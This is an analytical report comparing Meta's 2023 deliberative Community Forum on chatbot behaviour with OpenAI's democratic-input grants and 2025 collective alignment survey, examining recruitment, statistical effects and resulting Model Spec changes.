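# Meta's Community Forum on generative AI and OpenAI's collective alignment work compared

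## Why did Meta consult the public on chatbots, and how did its 2023 forum work?

Companies that build AI chatbots decide how they behave by default, including whether a chatbot is identified as a bot, what it remembers about a user, which sources it cites, and whether it will play a romantic partner. People disagree about these choices because they have different values, so a company can't simply look up the correct setting.

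Meta and OpenAI have both sought the public's views on chatbots. In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sponsored an online event in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read about chatbots, discussed them in small groups and rated proposals for how they should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded ten experiments in democratic process in 2023. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey in which about 1,000 people ranked chatbot answers. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document stating how its models should behave.

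Meta gave its reasons four months before the event. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that Meta and firms like it put "values" into their models, which the models use to evaluate their own outputs. He thought those values should reflect viewpoints from throughout society. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the company kept the questions general because the technology was changing so fast that it wanted guidance on underlying values, which it could use in many later product decisions. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that sent an observer, reported that Meta did not promise in advance to act on the results.

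### What Deliberative Polling adds to a survey

An ordinary survey would have been much cheaper, but many people will answer survey questions about issues they have never thought about, such as whether a chatbot should draw on last month's conversations. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this lack of thought to "rational ignorance", meaning that one person's opinion has so little effect on public policy that studying the issue is rarely worth the effort.

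The political scientist James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling in 1988 to get around this. Organisers survey a sample of the public and give its members balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, without being asked to reach a consensus, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they answer the same survey again. The results are their private answers to the second survey and how those answers changed from the first. The Stanford lab, which Fishkin directs, counts more than 150 uses of the method in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

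*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the aim as finding out what a representative miniature of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Because that public is hypothetical, the results can differ from current opinion even if the process worked as intended. They can also differ because the participants were unusual. The two causes are hard to tell apart afterwards, so the details of recruitment matter a great deal.

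Meta calls its own events of this kind Community Forums. In 2022 it ran a pilot on climate misinformation, with 257 people in five countries by Meta's count. That December it held a much larger forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual-reality spaces). Stanford CDDRL's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports more than 6,300 deliberators from 32 countries and an agenda of 56 proposals. Aviv Ovadya, an advocate of deliberative methods who had seen the process from the inside, called it "a valuable proof of concept" in an article excerpted by The Living Library. He added that a truly democratic version would need to be more open and give participants more power. The chatbot forum reused the metaverse forum's design, video platform and partners.

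### Who did what

Meta's partners were Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a firm that applies behavioural research. Accounts of who did what overlap a bit. In Stanford's report on the event, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) write that the design followed the Deliberative Polling model under the Stanford lab's direction, in collaboration with Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team. The Behavioral Insights Team says that it "designed and delivered" the forum, developed the educational materials and analysed a sample of the discussions. Stanford supplied the video platform and, according to Democracy Technologies, administered the process. Meta sponsored the event and picked the countries.

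Meta also helped set the agenda, which departs from how Fishkin usually presents his method. Fishkin (2018) wrote that the process starts with an agenda from an advisory committee whose members hold different points of view. For the chatbot forum, Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford lab chose the topics together. Chang and colleagues write that an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts, so there was an outside check on how fairly the materials put each question. It is much less clear whether anyone outside Meta and Stanford could have added a question that Meta would rather not ask.

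### From the first survey to the second

Meta chose four countries where it has many users. The polling firm YouGov recruited adults separately in each, and participants deliberated in their own language with others from their country. Chang and colleagues therefore advise treating the forum as four independent deliberations. The target was 200 participants per country, and nearly twice as many took part.

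YouGov uses opt-in panels of people who have volunteered to take surveys. It interviewed 16,344 panel members for the baseline survey and asked all of them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. About a third, 5,476 people, said they would. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to the forum as the treatment group and used the other 1,502 as a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the data, describes the assignment as random. The control group answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion.

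Invitees received a 50-page information pack, also available in video versions, on how chatbots work and what the forum would discuss. The agenda had 38 proposals under two headings: how chatbots should offer guidance and advice, and how they should interact with people. Each proposal came with background and arguments for and against. Respondents rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) or chose "no opinion". Many proposals came in sets that varied one condition at a time. For example, one would let chatbots use a person's past conversations even if that person did not know, another required that the user be informed, and a third also required that the user could view and delete the history. Comparing the ratings shows whether people object to the memory itself or to the secrecy.

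The forum took place by online video over the weekend of 28 and 29 October 2023. Each day, participants met in small groups and then joined a plenary session, which together took about three hours. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports 166 groups of about ten people each.

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform ran the discussion in these rooms without a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform's standard settings. Participants click a button to join a visible queue, and each speaker gets 45 seconds. Someone who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a private prompt on screen, sometimes with an argument the group has not yet discussed. Any member can call a vote on moving to the next proposal, which passes if more than half of the responses, and at least two people, agree.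 The software also moves the group on once a proposal has used 120% of its allotted time. In the last fifteen minutes, each person can submit a question for the experts, and the group ranks and edits the questions before choosing two.

This moderation consists mostly of timers, queues and polls, although people often call it AI moderation. It uses machine learning to transcribe discussions live, flag abusive language to human supervisors, and track which arguments have come up.

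The chosen questions went to a panel of six experts in the plenary session. After the final plenary, participants took the second survey. They were paid for their time.

The observer from Democracy Technologies saw substantive exchanges in the automated rooms but also a lot of silence, because many speakers did not realise that they could hand over before their 45 seconds ran out. Some people kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. The best evidence in the platform's favour comes from a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues summarise. Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on ordinary video chat with a human moderator, or on this platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three settings.

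Participants spent fairly little time in discussion. Gelauff and colleagues report that a typical participant was scheduled for four small-group sessions totaling 3.8 hours, but that people spent 3,243 hours in the rooms overall. That averages about two hours for each of the 1,602 people who entered at least one room. In a group of ten, this allows an average of roughly twelve minutes of speaking time per person, at most.

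### How representative were the participants?

The recruitment table in Stanford's report makes it possible to follow the sample as it shrank.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Final participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
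| Share of those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Assigned to control | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Final controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Share of controls | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

The 1,545 final participants were 38.9% of the 3,974 people invited and a little over 9.4% of everyone interviewed. The lower figure slightly overstates the losses because the 1,502 controls never had the chance to attend, but most of the drop comes from people who were not interested or did not show up. The people interviewed had already volunteered for a survey panel.

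Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the participants "highly representative" and say that the results generalise to the population of each country. They base this on weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample's make-up matches the country's. YouGov used a procedure called raking, which adjusts the weights to match the country's mix of age and gender, then adjusts them again for education. The second adjustment throws age and gender off slightly, so the process repeats until all three match. In the United States, YouGov also matched and weighted on race, using census survey data as the target.

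Some groups had to be weighted heavily. In one table of the Stanford report, 7.74% of the Brazilian participants (26 of 336) had primary education or less. In another table the figure is 21.7%, presumably after weighting. If so, each of those 26 people counted almost three times, and together they represented more than a fifth of Brazilian adults.

The bigger problem is that raking can only correct for the traits included in it. If the retired people who sign up for a weekend of talking about AI are keener on technology than other retired people, giving them more weight doesn't help. Around 60% of participants in each country had already used ChatGPT or something like it, and prior use was not one of the weighting variables. Chang and colleagues found that where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious about the proposals. A sample with too many users would therefore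 make the public look more permissive than it is. The forum's claim to represent four national populations seems too strong for this evidence. It would be safer to say that it represents adults on YouGov's panels who were willing to spend a weekend on it.

### What the control group can and cannot fix

People's answers can change between two surveys even if they don't attend a forum, because they have seen the questions before or because the news has changed. Stanford therefore subtracted the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change over the same period, a method called difference in differences.

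One German result shows why a control group is necessary. Support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user fell by about 0.69 points among participants, but it also fell by 0.50 points among the controls, who had done no reading or discussion. The 0.19-point difference that could be due to deliberation is not statistically significant.

The subtraction works only if the two groups are alike in everything except the forum. Random assignment would have made the 3,974 invited people and the 1,502 controls comparable, but the final groups may not be, because 73.8% of the controls finished and only 38.9% of the invited people did. A gap is unsurprising, since controls only had to fill in another questionnaire while participants had to give up part of a weekend. Nearly all of the loss among invited people happened before the discussions began, as 1,602 entered a room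 and 1,545 ended up in the analysis. When many people don't turn up, the standard way to keep the benefit of randomisation is to compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group. That isn't possible here, because the organisers sent the second survey only to those invited people who had attended.

Stanford could check whether the participants and controls who remained had started out with similar views. On the 36 proposals in this comparison, the two groups differed significantly before the forum on three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two such differences per country at the usual 5% threshold, so these three countries look fine, but in Germany the groups differed on 13.

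Chang and colleagues reply that the German gaps were small and that both groups always fell on the same side of the midpoint. The largest was 1.1 points, on letting informed users have any relationship they like with a chatbot, including a romantic one (4.83 for controls, 3.77 for participants). That is fair, but 13 gaps are far too many to be chance, and several show that the Germans who took part were warier than the controls of romantic chatbots, undisclosed humanlike chatbots and bots that use people's online activity. So self-selection can also make a sample more cautious, whereas the worry about ChatGPT users is that they are less cautious than the public.

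A difference-in-differences estimate can still be valid when the groups differ at the start, because a constant gap cancels out in the subtraction. The method fails if the groups' views would have changed by different amounts without the forum, and the baseline check cannot rule that out. The check also compares participants only with controls, all of whom had expressed interest. It leaves out the 10,868 people who took the baseline survey but did not express interest, whose views would show most directly how much the volunteers differed from everyone else.

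## What did the forum's participants conclude, and what did deliberation change?

By the end of the weekend, most participants in all four countries would let chatbots remember past conversations and imitate people, as long as users knew about it. The forum is better evidence of these final views than of how deliberation affected them, because few opinions clearly changed more than they did in the control group.

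### Where participants ended up

The table shows the share of respondents in favour of each of ten proposals in the second survey. The figures come from the country tables that Chang and colleagues published. Respondents who chose the midpoint or "no opinion" don't count as in favour.

| In favour after the forum | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
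| Use past conversations if the user knows | 77.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can view and delete them | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| Use online activity to personalise answers | 65.0% | 32.1% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 83.2% | 58.4% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 23.6% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
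| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Let informed users do anything they like, including romance | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73.3% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.1% |

Support for using past conversations is 40 to 50 percentage points higher in every country when users are told about it. The right to view and delete the history adds only another 3 to 7 points. Most people evidently objected to the secrecy rather than the memory. Meta has since described "an overwhelming consensus" for memory with notice, which fits Spain but is a bit strong for Germany and the United States, where about three-quarters agreed.

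Countries differed more on whether chatbots should draw on what people do elsewhere online. Most Brazilians favoured this even when the proposal did not mention permission, while only 58.4% of Germans favoured it with permission. Majorities everywhere also wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses that don't rely on user data. Many people must have supported both standardised responses and personalisation with permission, because the two shares add up to well over 100% in each country. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that people want personalisation to be off until the user allows it, which seems right.

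Spain was the only country where a majority of participants (53.7%) said chatbots should be humanlike when the question set no conditions. Majorities in all four countries accepted humanlike chatbots if users know they are talking to one, although the American majority was slim. Between 56.2% and 71.2% of participants in each country would let a chatbot use conversational tactics to get informed users to express their deepest thoughts and feelings. The proposal's wording may have increased agreement, since it named a benefit ("to offer the greatest potential support") and no drawback, although the briefing materials gave both sides.

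The answers on romance are hard to reconcile. About three-quarters of participants wanted developers to train chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, and only about 37% would let informed users do anything they like, "including romantic relationships". Another proposal, which didn't mention romance, would let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. It got more support than the informed-user proposal in every country. In Brazil, 63.7% supported it, and at least 41.9% must have favoured both this freedom and the limit to friendly companionship. Participants seem to have reacted to the word "romantic" more than to the general question of how much freedom users should have.

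Participants were also wary of offensive answers, though less so from a chatbot playing an entertaining character. Depending on the country, between 33.3% and 40.7% would let an assistant respond in ways that some people might find offensive. For an entertaining character, support was between 44.8% and 52.7%, with a majority only in the United States. Around 70% or more in each country wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is.

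Majorities in every country approved of three kinds of sources: peer-reviewed science or major press outlets, globally recognised bodies such as the World Health Organization, and the user's national organisations. Germans were the least keen on national organisations (51%). Support for drawing perspectives from national organisations was 61.3% to 70.4% if the chatbot excluded perspectives that violate fundamental rights or marginalise some groups, but 30.0% to 43.7% if it used those organisations regardless of their human rights record. Between 62.3% and 75.2% also wanted chatbots to cite local media and national guidance even where these contradict the values of the company that made the chatbot.

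No option won a majority on how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot. Disclosing this once, at registration, was the most popular choice in every country, with support ranging from 39% in the United States to 49% in Germany. Periodic reminders came second everywhere except Brazil, where 27% wanted a reminder with every response. Before the forum, Americans preferred a reminder with every response (33.6%), but support for this fell to 19% afterward. No more than 5% in any country thought disclosure was unnecessary.

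There were some large differences of opinion within countries. Before the forum, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more supportive than older Americans of romantic and other unrestricted uses, and significant gaps remained afterwards. About 60% of German men would allow potentially offensive answers, compared with about 35% of German women. Stanford CDDRL reported that the views of people who had used AI and people who had not moved closer together. This was generally true, but in Brazil and Spain the two groups moved apart on offensive answers. Some of the subgroup results are based on very few people. For example, the sample included only 52 Brazilians aged 18 to 24, who became about 30 points less supportive of using past conversations without notice.

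### How much did deliberation change?

Deliberation had its clearest effect on support for using past conversations without telling the user. In Brazil, participants' average support fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on the 0–10 scale, a change of −1.06, while the control group's average rose from 5.75 to 5.85, a change of about +0.09 before rounding. The difference between these changes, −1.148, was the largest effect in any country.

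The gap between the two Brazilian groups grew from 0.67 points in the first survey to 1.83 in the second. If an unusual first survey had caused the initial gap, it should have shrunk. Participants in every country, not just Brazil, turned against this proposal by more than the controls did.

| Change in support for using past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
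|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | −1.06 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| Control group | +0.09 | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.37 |
| Difference in differences | −1.148 | −0.46 | −0.491 | −0.595 |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Support for using past conversations with notice and deletion rights rose relative to the controls in all four countries, and significantly in all but Germany. The largest rise was 0.987 points, in Spain. Because the countries deliberated separately, a rise in all four is better evidence than a single significant result. Deliberation seems to have made people more insistent on notice and control, and more comfortable with the use of past conversations once they had both.

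The other results are much less consistent. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in four countries, for 144 comparisons. They found 30 significant differences: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about 7 in total at the 5% threshold. They used ordinary t-tests and mention no correction for running so many.

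Thirty is far more than the 7 expected by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Ten of the results also pass a stricter 1% threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two. The other 20 are individually weak, and there is no way to tell which are flukes. The American total of 4 is not strong evidence, since chance would produce about 2.

Five of the eight German results concern proposals on which participants and controls already disagreed significantly before the forum. In all five, the initial gap then shrank or reversed. Deliberation could have caused this, but so could regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average.

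More than half of the largest effect attributed to deliberation in Germany came from a change among controls, who did not deliberate. Support for relying primarily on the user's national organisations for information rose by 0.48 points among participants and fell by 0.53 among controls, a difference of 1.009. German participants also became slightly less supportive of letting people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing. The estimated effect is still a significant increase of 0.451, because support fell further among controls.

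Meta's account of the changes was less careful. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that agreement with using past conversations if people know about it "rose as a result of the deliberations". The results support this claim in Spain, where support rose by 0.895 points relative to the control group. In the United States, the share in favour rose from 67.2% to 74.5%, but many people had moved out of "no opinion", and the average rating rose by 0.09 points among both participants and controls. In Brazil and Germany, the share in favour fell slightly.

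### Did participants become more positive about AI?

Meta and Stanford both publicised the finding that participants came to see AI more positively. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said in Stanford CDDRL's announcement that the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion".

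All four increases are statistically significant, but only as before-and-after changes among participants. Chang and colleagues published no control comparison for this question, and where they did publish one, the evidence for such changes was often weaker. American participants' ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals, but only 4 of those changes remained significant after subtracting the control group's. Some real effects may have been lost, since a comparison between two groups is noisier than a before-and-after change in one. The American increase of 4.6 points is equivalent to about 18 people out of 393, and it would be unwise to credit it to deliberation without knowing how the control group's answers changed.

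Even if the forum caused the increase, the discussions may not have been responsible. Between the surveys, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and it rose in the other countries too. Some people may have come to view AI more favorably because they had tried it.

Participants became more critical of chatbots in at least one respect. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, and in Spain from 52.6% to 63.9%. No control comparison has been published for these results.

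### What did participants learn?

The surveys included five factual questions about AI, and the briefing materials contained all the answers. In every country, participants improved most on the question about the meaning of chatbot "hallucinations", which are false statements presented as true. The share of correct answers rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany, from 29.1% to 45.5% in Spain, from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States and from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil.

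The German gain of 20.5 points is probably the source of Broxmeyer's claim, in Meta's announcement, that participants' "perspectives" changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". The largest shift in opinion in the Stanford report's country tables is about 16 points, so Meta appears to have presented learning a definition as a change of opinion.

Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single correct answer, knowledge gains coincided with fewer "don't know" responses. They suggest that participants were filling gaps in their knowledge more than correcting false beliefs. The knowledge results have no control comparison, but answering the same survey twice seems unlikely to produce a gain as large as the German one.

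Participants still had gaps in their knowledge after deliberating. Averaged over the five questions, correct answers rose from about 41% to 50% in the United States, 36% to 48% in Germany, 35% to 45% in Spain and 30% to 34% in Brazil. Even after the reading, discussions and expert panels, fewer than half of participants in every country could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and in Brazil slightly fewer could do so than before. These results fall short of the ideal of an informed public, although people can have a reasonable view on whether a chatbot should secretly remember them without understanding language models.

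### Did people rethink their views or just move together?

An average can hide how individuals changed. Average support for a proposal can fall by one point because everyone's support fell by one point, or because some people turned strongly against it while others became slightly more supportive. Goyal and colleagues tried to distinguish such cases by measuring opinion mixing, which is how much deliberation changes the order of participants from most to least in favour.

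Their measure is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and David rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If they all move up a point, every pair stays in the same order and tau is 1. If their second ratings are instead 4, 2, 8 and 6, the average and the spread stay the same, but Ana has overtaken Ben and Carla has overtaken David. Four of the six pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33.

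Goyal and colleagues calculated tau for 44 questions from the 2023 forum. It was lower among participants than controls on 41 questions (93%) and equal on two. The median was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. In the 2022 metaverse forum, tau was similarly lower among participants on 69 of 71 questions.

The direction is very consistent, but the effect is smaller than a reader might assume from the 93%. A tau of 0.327 means that about 66% of pairs kept their order, compared with about 69% in the control group. Nearly a third of the control group's pairs switched places without any deliberation, so people's ratings are quite unstable from one survey to the next. Goyal and colleagues also seem to pool the four countries, so a little of the reordering could come from whole countries moving past each other.

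Participants' views also converged. The variance (spread) of their ratings fell on 40 of the 44 questions, with a median drop of 9.3%. But it also fell on nearly every question in the control group, by a median of 5.8%, so most of a typical drop would probably have happened without deliberation. Deliberation doesn't reliably produce convergence, since variance rose on 39% of the questions in the metaverse forum.

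Goyal and colleagues argue that the reordering suggests people were genuinely reconsidering their views. It does count against the idea that everyone simply drifted in the same direction. But tau doesn't show why people's answers changed. It would also fall if people followed whoever happened to be in their group, or if a tiring weekend made them answer more carelessly.

Transcripts could help, but Goyal and colleagues could not cleanly match those from the 2023 forum to the survey questions, so they studied a 2021 deliberation with 38 American colleges and universities. They used GPT-4 models to rate 6,232 statements. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger when their statements scored higher for justification. New arguments made no detectable difference. The justification score only measured whether a statement included examples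 or anecdotes, which can also support a bad argument, so the result does not establish that sound reasoning persuaded people. The study was also correlational, so people may have voiced support because they were already changing their minds.

There is little record of how participants in the chatbot forum reasoned. The observer from Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss romantic relationships with chatbots. One speaker had no objection and cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy, then added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. The second speaker was weighing a consideration against their first reaction, which the method is meant to encourage, but nobody has shown how typical this was.

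A later experiment suggests that some of the change may not have required group discussion. Hewitt and colleagues had Americans discuss policy proposals, including 34 from this forum, with one of six AI models for about ten minutes. On the forum's proposals, their average views tended to move in the same directions as those of the American participants in 2023. People who chatted with a model about travel instead showed no such pattern. The spread of opinion had shrunk after deliberation, but it did not shrink after the chats and if anything grew slightly. Hearing the arguments may therefore be enough to move average opinion, but people may need to talk to one another for their views to converge.

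## How has OpenAI gathered public input through grants and surveys?

OpenAI began in May 2023, five months before Meta's forum, by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to invent and test democratic methods of consultation. In 2025 it ran its own survey, looked for places where people disagreed with the Model Spec, and proposed changes. One of these, on political content, clearly made it into the published Spec. OpenAI held back two others that many participants wanted.

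### Ten experiments in democratic process

OpenAI's 2023 call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI*, defines a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate and decide on an outcome by transparent means. Applicants could design the rest of the process themselves. OpenAI suggested that questions about a minority might call for extra participants from that group, and that participants could decide by majority vote or leave the decision to elected representatives or a randomly chosen jury.

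OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now", so "decide" is too strong a word for what the grants offered. OpenAI also wrote that improving the process mattered more than the specific answers. The grants are therefore better judged as research into methods than as a consultation about ChatGPT.

Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October 2023. OpenAI suggested questions such as how far a chatbot should adapt to a user's tastes and when it should offer emotional support or medical advice. It limited the topic to model behaviour so that people could test a recommendation by changing a model and comparing it with the original.

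Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams, whose work OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reviews. Three of them show how different the approaches were:

- Democratic Fine-Tuning built a chatbot that presented people with scenarios and produced "value cards", which participants could then review and evaluate.
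- Generative Social Choice looked for a few positions that would show the range of opinion in a group while finding some common ground. Simple voting does this badly. If 60% of a group hold one view and 40% another, a majority vote on each of five statements can give all five to the larger side. The team used mathematical theory to strike a better balance.
- Collective Dialogues looked for policies that people on opposing sides could support. It combined AI with human steps, such as having experts curate clauses that AI had written and putting a policy to a final vote.

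Some grantees ran deliberations. The Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale teams both found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held focus groups online and in person, but had trouble transcribing them because speech recognition software worked poorly in Tagalog and other Filipino languages.

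In Collective Dialogues, every guideline that the process produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. The team had designed the process to find proposals with this kind of support, so the result shows that such wording exists, not that Americans agree about vaccines. A few people in each session opposed any restriction on what an AI assistant could answer, but a majority vote overrode them.

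Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should either reach people's more stable values or run often enough to catch real changes. But some of the instability may be noise in how people answer surveys, as the unstable ratings in Meta's control group suggest. Asking more often won't help much if people give slightly random answers each time.

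Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave in general. Most teams struggled to recruit people with little internet access, whose views might have offset this optimism.

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers. Its job was to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into OpenAI's models, and to run pilots using the grantees' prototypes. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said the studies had informed some changes to the Spec but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

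### What participants in the 2025 survey did

For the survey it published in August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their native language but had to be able to read English, so those in countries like Japan or Chile were not typical of people there. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias.

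Participants saw made-up requests to a chatbot and did not read the Model Spec itself. The requests were based on parts of the Spec about which people could reasonably disagree, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

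Each person worked through between 5 and 20 of these prompts. For each one, they:

1. ranked four possible answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions about the best response, with the fourth coming from its GPT-4o model;
2. explained their ranking;
3. rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this);
4. added and rated criteria of their own, if they wanted to.

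Choosing the best of four answers is much easier than commenting on a long policy document, and participants' explanations gave OpenAI some idea of why they chose what they did. But participants could only react to the situations OpenAI had picked. They also judged each one separately, without discussion or briefing, so a person could favour a permissive answer without thinking about what would happen if a chatbot gave it to millions of people.

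### What does 80% agreement measure?

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, apply the Spec to rank each set of four answers. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average.

OpenAI does not explain how it counted agreement. If it compared the answers in pairs, a random ranking would agree with a participant's on an average of three of the six pairs in each set of four answers, and 80% agreement would mean nearly five.

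OpenAI also broke the results down by section of the Spec, using only the conversations that GPT-5 Thinking had graded as most relevant to each section. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure compares people's preferences with one model's interpretation of the Spec. It doesn't directly measure whether people like ChatGPT's answers. Other models might interpret the Spec differently. For example, one rule is that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI says this could lead to several different rankings.

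A more serious problem is that the ranker might agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained it on data related to human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affects how it interprets the Spec. If the same model still agreed with people 75% of the time without the Spec, the Spec would explain little of the agreement. OpenAI does not report testing this, so the survey is weak evidence that the public agrees with the Spec as written. The relative results are more useful, since they at least show where to look for disagreement.

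### From disagreements to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into changes to the Spec.

In the automated version, a reasoning model searched the rankings and explanations for patterns of disagreement and proposed new wording. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the answers again using the amended Spec, and OpenAI kept proposals that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The proposals overlapped substantially whether the model received conversations in large batches or one at a time.

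In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it.

The researcher could notice things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the main argument for automation is that a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

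The automated test is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI used the same ranker to identify disagreements and to decide whether a proposal had fixed them. A proposal could therefore pass by fitting the quirks of that model, or of these 1,000 people, unless OpenAI tested it on rankings it had set aside. OpenAI does not mention doing so.

OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals in either version. It acknowledges that its interpretation may therefore differ from what they meant, and that finding out would require asking people about each proposed change and its effects. The omission seems big, because preferring one answer to another does not commit anyone to a general rule. Someone might prefer a blunt reply to a question about astrology without wanting chatbots to be blunt about every unproven belief.

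OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the public's preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not capture, such as mass manipulation. It distinguished clarifications, which made the existing principles easier to understand, from changes to the principles themselves. It was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users and developers can't override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a general procedure in which anyone at the company can propose a change and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. This procedure gives survey participants no formal role in the approval.

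### What changed in the Model Spec?

The easiest change to follow concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content written for an unspecified or broad audience, with the same restriction. It adds that this applies to any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign.

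The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the new wording almost word for word, along with an example in which the model agrees to write a speech supporting a candidate. The new text clarifies whether "general" content includes a speech for a named candidate, which someone reading the old text could have wondered about.

The survey may also have led to a second change, on pseudoscience. In the October edition, the section on hateful content has an example in which the model agrees to argue that conversion therapy for gay and transgender people is outdated and harmful. The edition that OpenAI (2025) published in April, before the survey results, did not have this example in that section. Participants had disagreed with the ranker about criticism of pseudoscience, among other areas, so the survey is a plausible source. But OpenAI also rewrote other examples in the section,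 replacing flat refusals with offers of alternative help, so it could have added this one as part of a wider revision.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another vendor's summary, agrees with OwnYourAI on the two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people or groups. Many participants favoured it, but OpenAI was worried about large-scale individualised political targeting.

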